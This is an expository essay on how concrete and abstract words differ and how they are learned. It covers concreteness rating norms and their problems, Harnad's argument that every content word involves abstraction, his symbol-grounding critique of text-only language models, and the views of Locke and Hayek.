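# Concrete and abstract words in children and language models, and whether abstraction can come before experience

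## What "concrete" and "abstract" mean, and what is being asked

Concrete words, such as "apple", name things that people can perceive through the senses, while abstract words, such as "justice", name things that nobody can point to. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers use the distinction to study how people learn, remember and understand language. The observation that children say "apple" years before they say "justice" has shaped much of this work. Many have based a theory of the mind on it, in which a learner first perceives things through the senses and only later builds abstract concepts from those perceptions. Language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict words, now write competently about apples and justice, and some of them have learned only from text. Researchers can therefore study language models as well as children when they ask whether a learner needs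 perceptual experience before it can have abstract concepts.

Whether abstraction can come before experience depends on what "abstract" means. The word "animal" seems concrete compared with "justice", because people can see and touch animals, but abstract compared with "apple", because it covers ants, whales and poodles, which look very different. A toddler who uses "animal" only for one stuffed elephant has learned the word but not yet the category.

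### Three senses of the distinction

Each of those comparisons involves a different property. A word is *perceptible or imperceptible* depending on whether people can directly sense what it names. It is more *specific or general* depending on how many kinds of thing its category includes, so "poodle" is more specific than "dog", and "dog" is more specific than "animal". The contrast between *instance and class* is about what the learner knows, not about the word. A child who has learned that this round red thing is called "apple" knows an instance. If the child also learns that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, they know a pattern that holds across a class and can apply it to objects whose names are still unfamiliar.

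*Abstraction* is the mental operation of treating different things as the same by using some of their features and ignoring the rest. Even the word "dog" requires it, so some philosophers hold that every word is abstract. Metaphysicians also divide objects into concrete ones, such as a computer, and abstract ones, such as the number 2, but that distinction is about what exists, not how anyone learns.

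Langland-Hassan and Davis (2022), in *A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts*, use two examples to show that how general a word is and whether we can perceive what it names are separate properties. "Organism" is a very general word, but anyone who sees a dog sees an organism just as clearly. "Seven" names something with no location, size or colour, yet it has exactly one referent, whereas "organism" covers many different things. Bolognesi (2025), in *Beyond concreteness*, takes a similar comparison from the linguists Dancygier and Sweetser. "Black oak" is more specific than "tree" but no more concrete, and "ponder" is more specific than "think" but just as abstract. "My grief on Tuesday" is also highly specific, but no one else can see, hear or touch what it names. The person grieving does feel it, and researchers disagree about whether such inner feeling counts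 as perception.

Each sense implies a different claim about what is learned first. If the perceptible comes before the imperceptible, children should learn both "apple" and "animal" before "justice". If the specific comes before the general, they should learn "poodle" before "dog" and "dog" before "animal". If instances come before classes, a learner should handle many single cases before it shows any grasp of the pattern they share. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the others. If a child says "dog" at one and "justice" at nine, she fits the first claim, but we still do not know whether she could tell animals from furniture before dogs from cats.

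The fact that children learn concrete words before abstract ones would also not be enough to show that abstract words depend on sensory experience. Children might learn "justice" later than "apple" because adults seldom say it to them, or because it takes some grasp of rules and blame that has little to do with eyesight.

### How psychologists measure concreteness

Research on the distinction between perceptible and imperceptible things relies mostly on *concreteness ratings*, which are people's average judgements, usually from 1 to 5, of how far they can experience a word's meaning through the senses or action. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman (2014) published an influential English set in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (a lemma is a dictionary form, such as "run" rather than "ran"). They recruited residents of the United States through a website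 for small paid tasks and gave each participant one or more lists of about 340 words. Every list began with ten words, among them "shirt", "infinity", "kick" and "theory", that introduced the range of the scale. After they excluded careless raters, 4,237 people remained, and each word had about 25 judgements. They also dropped any word or expression that more than 15 per cent of raters did not know, which left 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions such as "zebra crossing".

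Brysbaert and colleagues told the raters that a concrete word refers to something they can experience immediately through their senses or actions, and that the easiest way to explain it is to point or demonstrate. For example, one could explain "sweet" by giving someone sugar and "jump" by jumping. They said an abstract word refers to something the raters cannot experience directly, and that the easiest way to explain it is with other words. The scale ran from 1 ("language based") to 5 ("experience based"). These instructions combine what a word refers to with how someone would teach it. If a researcher later finds that people learn low-rated words through language, that result partly reflects the instructions the raters were given.

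The scores mostly agree with intuition. "Bicycle" averages 4.89 and "justice" 1.45, and *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this pair as its illustration. In a public copy of the data, *concreteness ratings*, all 28 people who rated "sled" gave it a 5, but "vertebrate", which covers fish, birds and people, still averages 4.38. So a general word can still be rated as highly concrete. Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli tested this on a larger scale by comparing ratings with each noun's place in WordNet, a database that arranges words in hierarchies from broad to narrow. Langland-Hassan and Davis report that the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.35, depending on how one calculates specificity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Concrete words do tend to be more specific, but the relationship is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

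Other scores are odd. "Deafening" gets 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, although both describe plain sensory experience. Brysbaert and colleagues had stressed that all the senses count, but the raters still judged largely by sight and touch, and the ratings even fall slightly as a word's association with hearing rises. "Atom" scores 3.34, though nobody has seen one unaided. "Loving" scores 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, although, as the paper points out, far more of the raters have probably loved than sailed.

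### Criticisms of the ratings

An average rating of 3 can mean that every rater chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual ratings spread around the average, is 0 in the first case and about 2 in the second. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, plotted averages against standard deviations for the 14,592 nouns in the Brysbaert norms and found only a handful of words near the middle on which raters roughly agreed. Some readers presumably take "deed" to mean a property document, for example, and others a heroic act. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, also describe strong agreement at the extremes and more disagreement between them. Two separate studies of Chinese words had 26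 words in common, most of them near the middle of the scale, and *Concreteness/abstractness ratings for two-character Chinese words in MELD-SCH* reports a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets of ratings. That is close to zero, but a low correlation is not very surprising with so few words in such a narrow range.

The problem extends well beyond the middle of the scale, because researchers' "abstract" lists are full of disputed words. Pollock checked the stimuli of twelve published experiments, and in all twelve the typical "abstract" word had a standard deviation above 1, which means that many raters had called it concrete. Cleaner lists are hard to build because only 275 nouns in the norms were known to every rater and have an average of 2 or below with a standard deviation of at most 1. At the concrete end, 2,888 well-known nouns have similarly clear ratings.

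Part of the disagreement comes from showing people words on their own. Löhr (2021), in *What Are Abstract Concepts?*, points out that a rater who sees "school" may think of a building or an institution. He recommends using sentences instead, such as "John enters the school after a break", which make clear which meaning is intended. Bolognesi cites evidence that raters agree much more when a sentence shows whether a word is literal or metaphorical. Researchers have begun to publish ratings of words in context. Knupleš, Frassinelli and colleagues, in *Literally Concrete or Figuratively Abstract?*, collected ratings for 5,814 verb-object combinations in three languages.

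Using sentences does not answer Löhr's other objection, that being able to see a thing doesn't mean one can learn its concept by seeing it. Children can see managers, but they don't learn the concept of a manager by looking at one. Löhr therefore proposes to call a concept concrete only if its telltale features are directly accessible to perception, movement or introspection, and if representing those features could plausibly be enough for having the concept. By this test, "ball" and "running" are concrete, while "atom" and "democracy" are not. "Fruit" and "animal" also fail, because their members look too unlike one another, as apples, bananas and pineapples do. This definition is closer to what a theory of learning needs than a test of visibility alone. But it makes generality part of concreteness again, and it requires the researcher to decide in advance which concepts experience could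 supply, which is the question in dispute. It seems safer to classify "animal" as both perceptible and general, and to leave open how anyone learns it.

Löhr (2023), in *Does the mind care about whether a word is abstract or concrete?*, goes further and argues that concreteness is probably not a natural kind. A natural kind is a grouping, like gold, whose members have enough in common that we can generalise reliably about them. Psychologists assume that concreteness makes certain words easier to process, but Löhr finds surprisingly little reason to believe this. The ratings form two peaks, one for concrete and one for abstract words, which some psychologists read as a sign of two different kinds of concept but which could equally mean that raters treat a five-point scale as a yes-or-no question. If Löhr is right, "grief", "seven" and "democracy" may have nothing in common except that nobody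 can point to them, and a learner might acquire each in a different way.

### The adult advantage for concrete words

Adults, who learned these words long ago, remember concrete words such as "dog" and "table" better than abstract words such as "freedom" and "idea", and in many experiments they recognise the concrete words faster too. Psychologists call this the concreteness effect, and it is the best-known finding about concreteness. The evidence on recognition is shaky. Pollock notes that more recent experiments, in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word, have found no difference, or even an advantage for abstract words after statistical controls.

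The effect holds up better for memory, although it at first disappeared when Pollock replaced the disputed words with clearer cases. Fifty people who heard lists of eight words recalled 58 per cent of the concrete words and 56 per cent of the abstract ones, a gap that chance could explain. A second experiment, with pairs of words, found no reliable difference either. But the abstract words in both experiments carried more emotion, and emotional words are easier to process. A third experiment matched emotion across the lists and found a real difference, with 62 people recalling 68 per cent of the concrete words and 62 per cent of the abstract ones.

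Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory (1971) holds that concrete words are easier because they activate a perceptual code as well as a verbal one, which gives a person two ways to recall them, while abstract words have mainly the verbal code. Schwanenflugel, Harnishfeger and Stowe (1988) proposed a rival account, context availability, in which concrete words are easier because people can readily think of a situation where the word would occur. On this account, "idea" is hard because no such situation comes readily to mind. Bolognesi found in large collections of English and Italian text that the number of different contexts a noun appears in depends mainly on how general it is, regardless of how concrete it is. Some effects that psychologists had attributed to concreteness may therefore be due to specificity. In another experiment from Bolognesi's group, Italian speakers sorted words into concrete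 and abstract, and they were quicker with specific words than with general ones in both categories.

A learner with no senses would have no perceptual codes, so on Paivio's account it should have no advantage for concrete words, at least not for the reason Paivio gives. On the context account, it could still have one, because text is full of contexts.

### Learning from the world and learning from text

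*Sensorimotor grounding* means connecting a word to what it names through perception and action, not through other words. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes asking university students what "red" means. They talk about colours, wavelengths and cells in the eye, but a child needs none of this to pick out red things. Sighted children learn the word from experience with things that people around them call red. Grounding also extends beyond the five senses. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, 3,500 people rated 39,707 concepts on six kinds of perception, including interoception (the sense of one's own body from within), and on action with five parts of the body. *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories* reports strong links to such experience even for categories like "science" and "unit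 of time", with hearing and interoception mattering more than they do for furniture or animals. These links exist in adults who already know the words, so they may be a source of the concepts or may have formed after people learned the concepts in some other way.

*Distributional learning* means learning about words from the words that appear around them in speech or text. Someone who had never met a "wug" but had read that wugs bark, chase cats and need walking would know a fair amount about wugs. The idea that one can infer a word's meaning from its linguistic contexts goes back to the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s, and Bolognesi traces present-day language models back to it.

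A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which start out random. In the most common form of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (or fragment of a word) that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and shifts all the values slightly to make that word more probable. Each adjustment, usually made on a batch of passages together, is called a training step, and training consists of a great many steps. *Surprisal* measures how poorly the model predicted a word, and training lowers its average across words. It is the negative logarithm, −log *p*, of the probability *p* that the model gave the word. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word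 with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0.

A *text-only model* is one trained on text without images, sound or action. Such a model receives both "apple" and "justice" as items in a sequence, so it can learn the difference between them only from how people use the two words. We can still ask which it learns first. *Age of acquisition* is the age, or for a model the training step, at which a word counts as learned by a stated criterion, and it depends heavily on that criterion. For example, a parent may count a word as learned once the child has said it, and a researcher may do so once the model's surprisal at the word has fallen most of the way to its final level. A model can meet this criterion for "justice" by learning that the word often follows "criminal", much as a child can say "animal" and mean the elephant.

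## The argument that every word names an abstraction

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues in *There is no Concrete* (2003) that a primrose is abstract, as a prime number is, although most people would call the primrose concrete. He reasons that nobody can recognise even a primrose without using some of its features and ignoring the rest. He developed the argument in *To Cognize is to Categorize* (2005). If he is right, a child's first words already involve abstraction, and no learner starts with purely concrete words and moves on to abstract ones later.

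### The steps

Set out one at a time, the steps are these:

1. No two moments of experience are exactly alike. A dog looks different from the side than it does a minute later from the front.
2. To recognise the dog the second time, a creature has to respond to something that the two moments have in common and ignore the many ways in which they differ.
3. Responding to some features and ignoring others is abstraction.
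4. Words name things that people can recognise again.
5. So every word names something that people can pick out only by abstraction, and this is as true of "primrose" as of "prime number".

The second step depends on a difference between seeing and recognising, which Harnad illustrates with a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. People who see two slightly different shapes in quick succession can say that they differ. But if they see only one and have to say which it is, they fail unless the shapes differ much more. Along a single dimension, such as size, people can identify only about seven values when they see them one at a time, though they can tell far more apart side by side. Recognition therefore uses little of the detail that people can see.

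The third step uses "abstraction" in an undemanding sense that does not imply reflection, language or a grasp of definitions. Pigeons routinely abstract in this sense. Harnad counts a pigeon as categorising, in a primitive way, once it has learned to peck one key for a black circle and another for a white one. He does not count sand, which also reacts differently to different winds, because it never learns and cannot make the same response to things that are merely of the same kind.

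Harnad also denies that "concrete" and "abstract" are opposites. He uses "concrete" to describe what an experience feels like and "abstract" to describe what a creature does with its input. He compares the pair to "abstract" and "concave", which have no particular relation to each other.

### Two men who remembered too much

Harnad illustrates life without abstraction with "Funes the Memorious", a 1942 short story by Jorge Luis Borges. Ireneo Funes, a young Uruguayan, falls from a horse and afterwards perceives and remembers everything. Stewart (1996) quotes the relevant passages in *Borges' Refutation of Nominalism in "Funes el memorioso"*. It bothers Funes that the dog he saw from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog he saw from the front at 3:15. His face in the mirror surprises him every time. He invents a number system in which 7,013 is "Máximo Pérez" and 7,014 is "the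 railroad", and he cannot or will not understand when the narrator explains that 365 means three hundreds, six tens and five ones. The narrator suspects that Funes could not really think, because "to think is to forget differences, generalize, make abstractions".

Stewart reads the story as an attack on nominalism, the view that only individual things are real and that general terms are mere names. John Locke had considered a language with a separate name for every bird and tree, and rejected it. He argued that nobody could remember all the names, that listeners would not know the names of things they had never encountered, and that such a language would do little for knowledge, which needs general terms. Borges removes the first problem by giving Funes a perfect memory. Funes plans the kind of language Locke rejected but drops it as too general, because even one leaf looks different to him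 each time he sees it.

Harnad thinks that Borges understated the effects of Funes's condition. In the story, Funes learns English, French, Portuguese and Latin. But if he really could not ignore differences, he could not have learned any word, including his private names for numbers, because he would never recognise the same number twice.

The story makes the argument vivid, but it is fiction, and it combines perfect memory with an inability to disregard details, though one can exist without the other. A phone can store every photograph in full and still group them by whose face is in them. Funes could have abstracted despite his perfect memory if he had also been able to disregard what he remembered. Harnad writes that recognition requires us to forget "or at least ignore" differences, and only ignoring them is essential.

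His real-life example is S., the stage memory artist Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades. In *The Making of Mind*, Luria reports that S. could recall material from performances decades earlier and that he turned every word he heard into an image. "Green" became a green flowerpot, and the number 1 a proud, well-built man. When he read that someone was leaning against a tree, he saw a linden surrounded by woods, and when he then read that the man was peering into a shop window, he had to start again. Abstract ideas tormented him. He could not grasp "infinity" because he could not see it, and when he tried to picture "nothing", he pictured something.

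Harnad takes this as evidence that the less a person can forget, the worse he is at abstract thought. The case supports that only weakly. Luria attributes S.'s difficulty to the images that crowded into his mind, and says S. solved problems better and faster than other people when he could picture all the data. According to Literary Hub's *The Man Who Remembered Everything and Thought It Was Normal*, S. memorized things by placing them in elaborate scenes and stories he made up, which is very unlike Funes's passive recording. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought S.'s mind was unusual for its extraordinarily concrete thinking as well as its memory, so his memory may not have caused the difficulty.

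S.'s case also fits poorly with the claim that "primrose" and "prime number" are alike. He had worked as a journalist and had no trouble with "tree" or "green", but he could not grasp "nothing" or "infinity", for which he could find no picture. He could do the abstraction that "tree" requires, yet he still found imperceptible things much harder to understand than perceptible ones.

### Features that experts find hard to describe

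Harnad uses the example of chicken-sexing to defend the second step against the objection that people just see a dog, with no sense of selecting or ignoring anything. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after they hatch, so they don't feed birds that will never lay. Professional sexers look at a chick's rear end for about half a second and can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy, but many say they don't know how they do it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

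Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years and asked him to circle the important region on a set of pictures. They noticed that a bump about the size of a pinhead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then showed 18 pictures to people with no experience, who judged 60.5 per cent of them correctly. After about a minute with a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, these novices got 84 per cent right. A comparison group that took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time.

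The instruction had not made the novices better chicken-sexers than the five professionals, even though the professionals averaged only 72 per cent on the same pictures. The pictures showed many rare and difficult cases, and a professional with a live chick can press the bump to see its shape more clearly. The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Before the instruction, the pictures that novices found hard were only weakly related to the ones that professionals found hard (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, which suggests that the professionals had already been relying on much the same feature that the novices were taught.

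Harnad somewhat exaggerates the experts' inability to explain themselves, since some of the sexers did describe males as "round" and females as "pointy". But he is right that people can use a feature for years without being able to describe it well. Horsey argues that the same is true of ordinary recognition, and that few people could say what makes them classify something as a chair or a tiger. He also cites experiments on reading, which feels to most adults like taking in whole words at a glance. Researchers asked people a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then showed them a word. People often said yes to "rows", presumably because they had turned the letters into sounds and arrived at "rose". So even when people feel that they simply see a dog, their brains may still have selected some features and ignored others.

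### Why similarity needs some features to count more

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every feature counts equally, any two things are exactly as similar as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling. It means that a learner can't tell dogs from cats by overall similarity alone, and has to select which features count.

For example, suppose that two yellow ducklings stand in a row with a grey cygnet between them. A predicate is a description that is either true or false of a thing, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of true and false across the three birds. If we count predicates that are true of exactly the same birds as one, there are eight predicates, and each can be expressed in ordinary English.

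| Predicate | Left duckling | Cygnet | Right duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is yellow | yes | no | yes |
| has a bird to its right | yes | yes | no |
| has a bird to its left | no | yes | yes |
| is the leftmost | yes | no | no |
| is a cygnet | no | yes | no |
| is the rightmost | no | no | yes |
| is a fish | no | no | no |

The two ducklings share "is a bird" and "is yellow". The left duckling and the cygnet share "is a bird" and "has a bird to its right", and the cygnet and the right duckling share "is a bird" and "has a bird to its left". Every pair must share exactly two predicates, because a predicate true of both birds is either true of the third or not. With *n* things there are 2^*n* predicates, and every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) of them. Counting differences doesn't help either, because each bird in the table has exactly two predicates that any given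 other bird lacks.

Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* gives a more general proof, counting possible predicates by what they entail instead of by which birds they happen to be true of. Harnad stresses that the list of features is infinite, since it includes items such as "not bigger than a breadbox", but the table shows that the difficulty arises with only eight.

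Some philosophers reply that many predicates do not correspond to real properties, and that only those that do should count. Blumson argues that several principled ways of trimming the list fail. One is to keep only the most specific predicates. In the table, these are the three that are each true of a single bird, so no pair shares any of them and all the pairs are again equally similar. His own solution is to keep all the properties but give more weight to the more natural or important ones. If "is yellow" counts for 5 and every other property counts for 1, the ducklings score 6 with each other, and each scores only 2 with the cygnet.

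The theorem supports the second step well, because it shows that overall similarity already depends on giving some features more weight than others. It doesn't establish where these weights come from. In Harnad's view, the senses supply many of them, because they detect only some features and make colour and shape stand out more than position. Training can supply others, as it does for chicken-sexers.

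### Vygotsky's version

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky had reached a similar conclusion about seventy years earlier in *Thinking and Speech* (1934). He wrote that a word relates to a whole class of objects, and that "every word is a concealed generalization". He thought communication depends on this generalization. To tell someone I am cold, I have to place my feeling in a class of experiences they also know.

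But Vygotsky called this generalisation a verbal act of thought and contrasted it sharply with immediate sensation, whereas Harnad finds abstraction wherever a creature recognises anything. Vygotsky considered it his main discovery that a word's meaning changes as a child grows, because the kind of generalisation behind it changes. Harnad's five steps include no comparable claim about development. A young child may apply a word to a chain of objects in which each resembles the next but no single feature runs through them all. An advanced concept also requires the child to single out elements and consider them apart from the experience in which they occurred, according to a passage in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on Language and Thought*. On this view, a toddler's "dog" is already a generalisation but may not yet involve abstraction in the full sense, even when the child and her mother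 use it for the same animals.

### Objections

A child's chain of objects raises a difficulty for Harnad, who needs the things a word names to have something in common that a learner can find. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and others have doubted that they do. It is hard to say what all views of all tables share, and harder still to say what all cases of goodness share. Harnad replies that people do sort these things correctly, so there must be some basis for it, and that the basis may take an either/or form, such as "has feature A or feature B". This reply works, but if either/or features count, then any collection of things has a feature in common, as Watanabe's theorem assumes. We then learn very little from knowing that things share a feature, and the question becomes which features a given learner can find. Harnad accepts that this is the question, and says that no model available when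 he wrote could be used to answer it on a human scale.

Words that seem to name a single thing are another possible exception. A proper name such as "Charlie" does not stand for a class, so Vygotsky's formula does not fit it well. Harnad's argument fits better, because a person has to recognise Charlie from different angles and on different days. S. found this hard, and the tutoring company Edublox quotes his complaint that faces are "so changeable". But recognising Charlie only requires ignoring differences between his own appearances. The name would stand for more than one person only if speakers also ignored the differences between Charlie and other people. People can also use the name "Homer" although nobody alive could recognise him, which suggests that the fourth step holds for a community or for typical words, but not for every speaker's use of every word.

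"This" is a better counterexample. Someone can say "Look at this!" about a flash of light that will never recur, without classifying it as anything. The rule for using "this" is general, but the word can refer to something particular. Harnad limits his claim to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and excludes function words such as "if", "not" and "the". "Every word" should therefore be read as "every content word". This weakens the argument only slightly, since "apple" and "justice" are both content words.

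The argument shows that neither "dog" nor "justice" is free of abstraction, but one could still be much more abstract than the other. Harnad says that prime numbers and primroses are "pretty much on a par", since he could learn either through trial and error with correction, or from an explanation whose words he already understood through his senses. But by his own description, prime numbers require more steps. He could learn to pick out primroses by guessing at flowers while an expert corrected him. For prime numbers, he would first need to learn to count, then to factor, and then to try factoring various numbers.

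The difficulty of learning a category also has little to do with whether people can see its members. Walls are easy to tell from floors, while day-old male chicks are very hard to tell from female ones, though all are visible. Harnad explains this by the alternatives a learner has to rule out. The features a learner must notice in a wall depend on whether they are comparing it with a floor or with another wall.

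Harnad does recognise degrees of abstractness, and he explains them by what a person is sorting. A person can sort round things from other things, or sort roundness from other features of things. This explains why "roundness" seems more abstract than "round", and why "justice" seems more abstract than "just". It does not explain why "justice" seems more abstract than "apple", because even "just" describes a quality that nobody can see in a verdict the way they can see that a plate is round.

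Harnad explains that difference separately, by arguing that people learn categories such as prime numbers mostly through language. The instructions for concreteness ratings drew on much the same idea. So despite the title *There is no Concrete*, his argument does not undermine the distinction between perceptible and imperceptible things. He objects to calling it a distinction between categories that involve abstraction and those that do not, and he seems to be right about that.

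### What follows about the order of learning

The argument's five steps specify what a learner must be able to do to have any content word, but not the order in which words are learned. A child who learned "justice" before "apple" would satisfy them as well as one who learned the words in the usual order. The steps are also compatible with learning "poodle" before "animal" or the reverse.

The steps also do not settle whether a learner needs experience before abstraction can begin. Harnad holds that evolution gave people the boundaries between basic colours, while chicken-sexers learn the boundary between male and female chicks through months of practice, and he counts both as abstraction. The economist Friedrich Hayek's stronger claim, that the abstract comes before the concrete, needs a separate argument.

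The argument does rule out one simple account of how children begin, in which they first attach words to raw experiences and only later work out what those experiences have in common. Harnad points out that a child cannot link the sound "dog" to dogs by repetition unless she already treats different glimpses as glimpses of the same kind of thing. Even a toddler who uses "animal" only for her stuffed elephant has to recognise it from the front and from behind, in daylight and in the dark, so she has already generalised across views of one toy, though not yet across animals.

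## Philosophical arguments about whether abstraction needs prior experience

Locke and Harnad both hold that experience comes before abstraction, though they give different accounts of how one leads to the other. Hayek holds that abstraction comes first and makes experience possible. Chalmers argues that a thinker could have abstract concepts without ever having sensed anything.

### Locke on general ideas

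In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke asks how most words come to be general when everything that exists is a particular thing. He answers with the example of a small child whose first ideas are of her nurse and her mother. These ideas are like pictures of the two women and represent nobody else, so she uses "nurse" and "mamma" only for them. Later she notices that many other beings resemble them in shape and other qualities. She then forms an idea of what they all share and calls it "man", by which Locke means any human being. He insists that she makes nothing new, but only leaves out whatever is peculiar to Peter, James, Mary and Jane and keeps what they have in common.

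The child can then repeat the process. If she leaves out the human shape but keeps a living body that senses and moves by itself, she has the idea of an animal. If she leaves out sense and movement too, she has the idea of a living thing, and by leaving out more she reaches "body", "substance" and finally "thing". On this account, a general idea is always a part of the more specific ideas below it.

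In Locke's account, children learn instances before classes, and specific categories before general ones. He explains ideas of imperceptible things, such as covetousness, differently. The mind forms such an idea by combining simpler ones, and people may combine different ones, so what one person calls covetousness another may not. The idea can come only after its parts, but Locke's account does not require it to come after general categories such as "animal".

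Locke's account doesn't explain how the child notices that other people resemble her nurse. By Watanabe's theorem, the nurse resembles other people no more than she resembles a kettle unless some features count for more than others. Human shape must therefore matter more to the child than, say, being next to the stove, and leaving features out cannot explain why it does.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepts that people keep picture-like records of what reaches their eyes, which he calls icons. But he denies that people could use icons to identify which animals are horses, because there are too many horse icons and they blend gradually into those of other animals. Harnad agrees with Locke that experience comes first, but he does not think complete pictures of individuals are enough for abstraction to start from.

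### Harnad's regress argument

Harnad's main argument for experience uses the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up a word, finds characters she cannot read, looks those up and finds more of the same. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round. He thinks a learner who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers do, by using what she knows about languages and the world, but that this would be impossible for someone with no first language.

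The argument goes like this:

1. A definition explains a word only to someone who already understands the words in it.
2. If she learned those words from definitions, she must first have understood the words in those definitions too.
3. A dictionary contains a finite number of words, so anyone who keeps tracing definitions back eventually goes round in a circle.
4. So nobody can learn every word from definitions, and a learner has to get some words in another way.
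5. That other way is through the senses and action.

Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), illustrates the fifth step with a person shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms. The mushrooms vary in colour, shape, size, texture, smell and taste, and some are poisonous. By eating them and feeling the effects, the castaway gradually learns to detect the features that distinguish the safe ones. This learning requires no words, and Harnad points out that animals and very young children have to learn all their categories this way. Another islander could help the castaway avoid some stomach aches by describing the safe kind, but only if the castaway already knew what words such as "spotted" and "bitter" referred to.

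This also explains how someone can learn the word "democracy" without being able to see a democracy. A definition is enough if the learner has already connected each content word in it to the world, either directly or through other definitions. A person can therefore learn any number of concepts for things she can't perceive, as long as she has perceived some other things.

The first four steps seem sound, but the fifth does not follow from them. They show that a learner needs some way into language besides definitions, but that way might not be sensory. Harnad allows that some of our feature detectors are innate, and he thinks people can learn function words such as "if", which have no referent, from the way others use them. Arguably, "two" and "because" work more like "if" than like "cat". Harnad's argument is convincing for "cat", because someone who could never pick out a cat would be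 missing much of what the word is for. It is less convincing for "prime number", because it is unclear what seeing anything would add for someone who could already do the proofs.

### Harnad on language models

*Language writ large* consists mostly of a conversation between Harnad and OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Harnad maintains that the model does not understand what it writes because it has no sensorimotor grounding. He argues that it cannot learn meanings indirectly through definitions either, since that kind of learning has to start from words that are already grounded. On this view, a text-only model would be no closer to understanding "justice" than "apple", even though people can learn the word "justice" without seeing justice.

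Harnad compares a language model to a dictionary. Both can teach a human reader new words, because the reader has already connected enough other words to the world. But the meaning of a dictionary's words depends on the people who compiled it, and Harnad thinks the meaning of a model's words depends in the same way on the people who wrote its training text. He calls this dependence parasitic.

Harnad says he cannot fully explain why GPT-4 does so well. He suspects that language has regularities which appear only in enormous quantities of text, and that these make up for some of what the model lacks. His second reason for denying that GPT-4 understands is that understanding feels like something, and he believes the model feels nothing. This reason is independent of the first, because a robot with cameras and hands might connect its words to the world and we would still not know why it should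 feel anything.

The comparison with a dictionary is only partly fair. A dictionary gives each word a short definition, whereas training text shows common words in use a vast number of times, in contexts as different as recipes and court reports. Harnad recognises this difference in scale and says that a model could extend its description of a category indefinitely, but he denies that any amount of description would provide grounding. If so, good results on text-only tests cannot refute him. Such tests can still show whether a model treats different words alike because of something they share, which is a kind of abstraction even if Harnad is right that the words mean nothing to the model.

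### Hayek on the primacy of the abstract

Hayek presented his view at a symposium in Alpbach, Austria, on 7 June 1968. It was published in English as *The Primacy of the Abstract* (1969) and in Spanish as *La primacía de lo abstracto* (2017). He remarks that he could have called it the primacy of the "general", but that this title would have been less startling. So his claim is about classes and kinds, and has little to do with whether a word names something visible.

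Hayek thinks the abstract comes before the concrete, even though the word "abstract" suggests something that a mind has drawn out of richer, more concrete material. In his view, the sensations, perceptions and images that seem basic to us are "the product of a superimposition of many 'classifications'". These classifications all happen at once, so we can't separate them and the result feels simple.

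Hayek uses "primacy" mainly to mean priority in explanation, and only secondarily priority in time. He agrees that concrete things are at the centre of conscious experience and that abstractions seem to come from them. But he thinks a mind must be able to sort events into kinds before it can experience any particular event, so a theory of the mind should begin with this sorting.

The basic unit of his theory is the disposition, a readiness to respond to a certain kind of stimulus with a certain kind of action. His example is a lion leaping at the neck of its prey. The exact movement depends on the prey's direction, distance and speed, on how smooth and how hard the ground is, and on the state of the lion's body. Each of these activates a disposition. If the prey is to the left, every leftward movement becomes easier to trigger, whether long or short, high or low. Soft ground does the same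 for movements with a stronger push, in any direction. No single disposition specifies a leap, but together they narrow the possible movements to one. The disposition for soft ground would also affect how the lion moved if it retreated.

This arrangement lets a few dispositions produce many different behaviours. If five features of the situation matter and each can take four values, the lion needs only 5 × 4 = 20 dispositions, but these can combine in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, and many of the resulting leaps may be new to it. Pressing a button on a machine, by contrast, produces the same response every time.

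Hayek explains perception in the same way. He holds that an animal's recognition of soft ground consists of the ground activating the kinds of movement that suit it. He cites experiments in which fish and birds responded in the same way to many different artificial objects that shared only a few very abstract features. He infers that most animals probably respond to such features long before they can identify individuals. He disagrees with the psychologist William James, who described a baby's experience as a buzzing confusion. Hayek suspects that babies experience a world that already has structure, but in which particular things are very indistinct. If he is right, Locke's child could not have started with clear pictures of two women.

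Hayek thinks that organisms first develop new dispositions to act, and that experience then selects the useful ones. He compares this to Karl Popper's view of science, in which people cannot derive general hypotheses logically from observations, so they propose them and then test them. Hayek thinks most patterns of action are probably innate, but says his theory does not require a choice between innate knowledge and learning.

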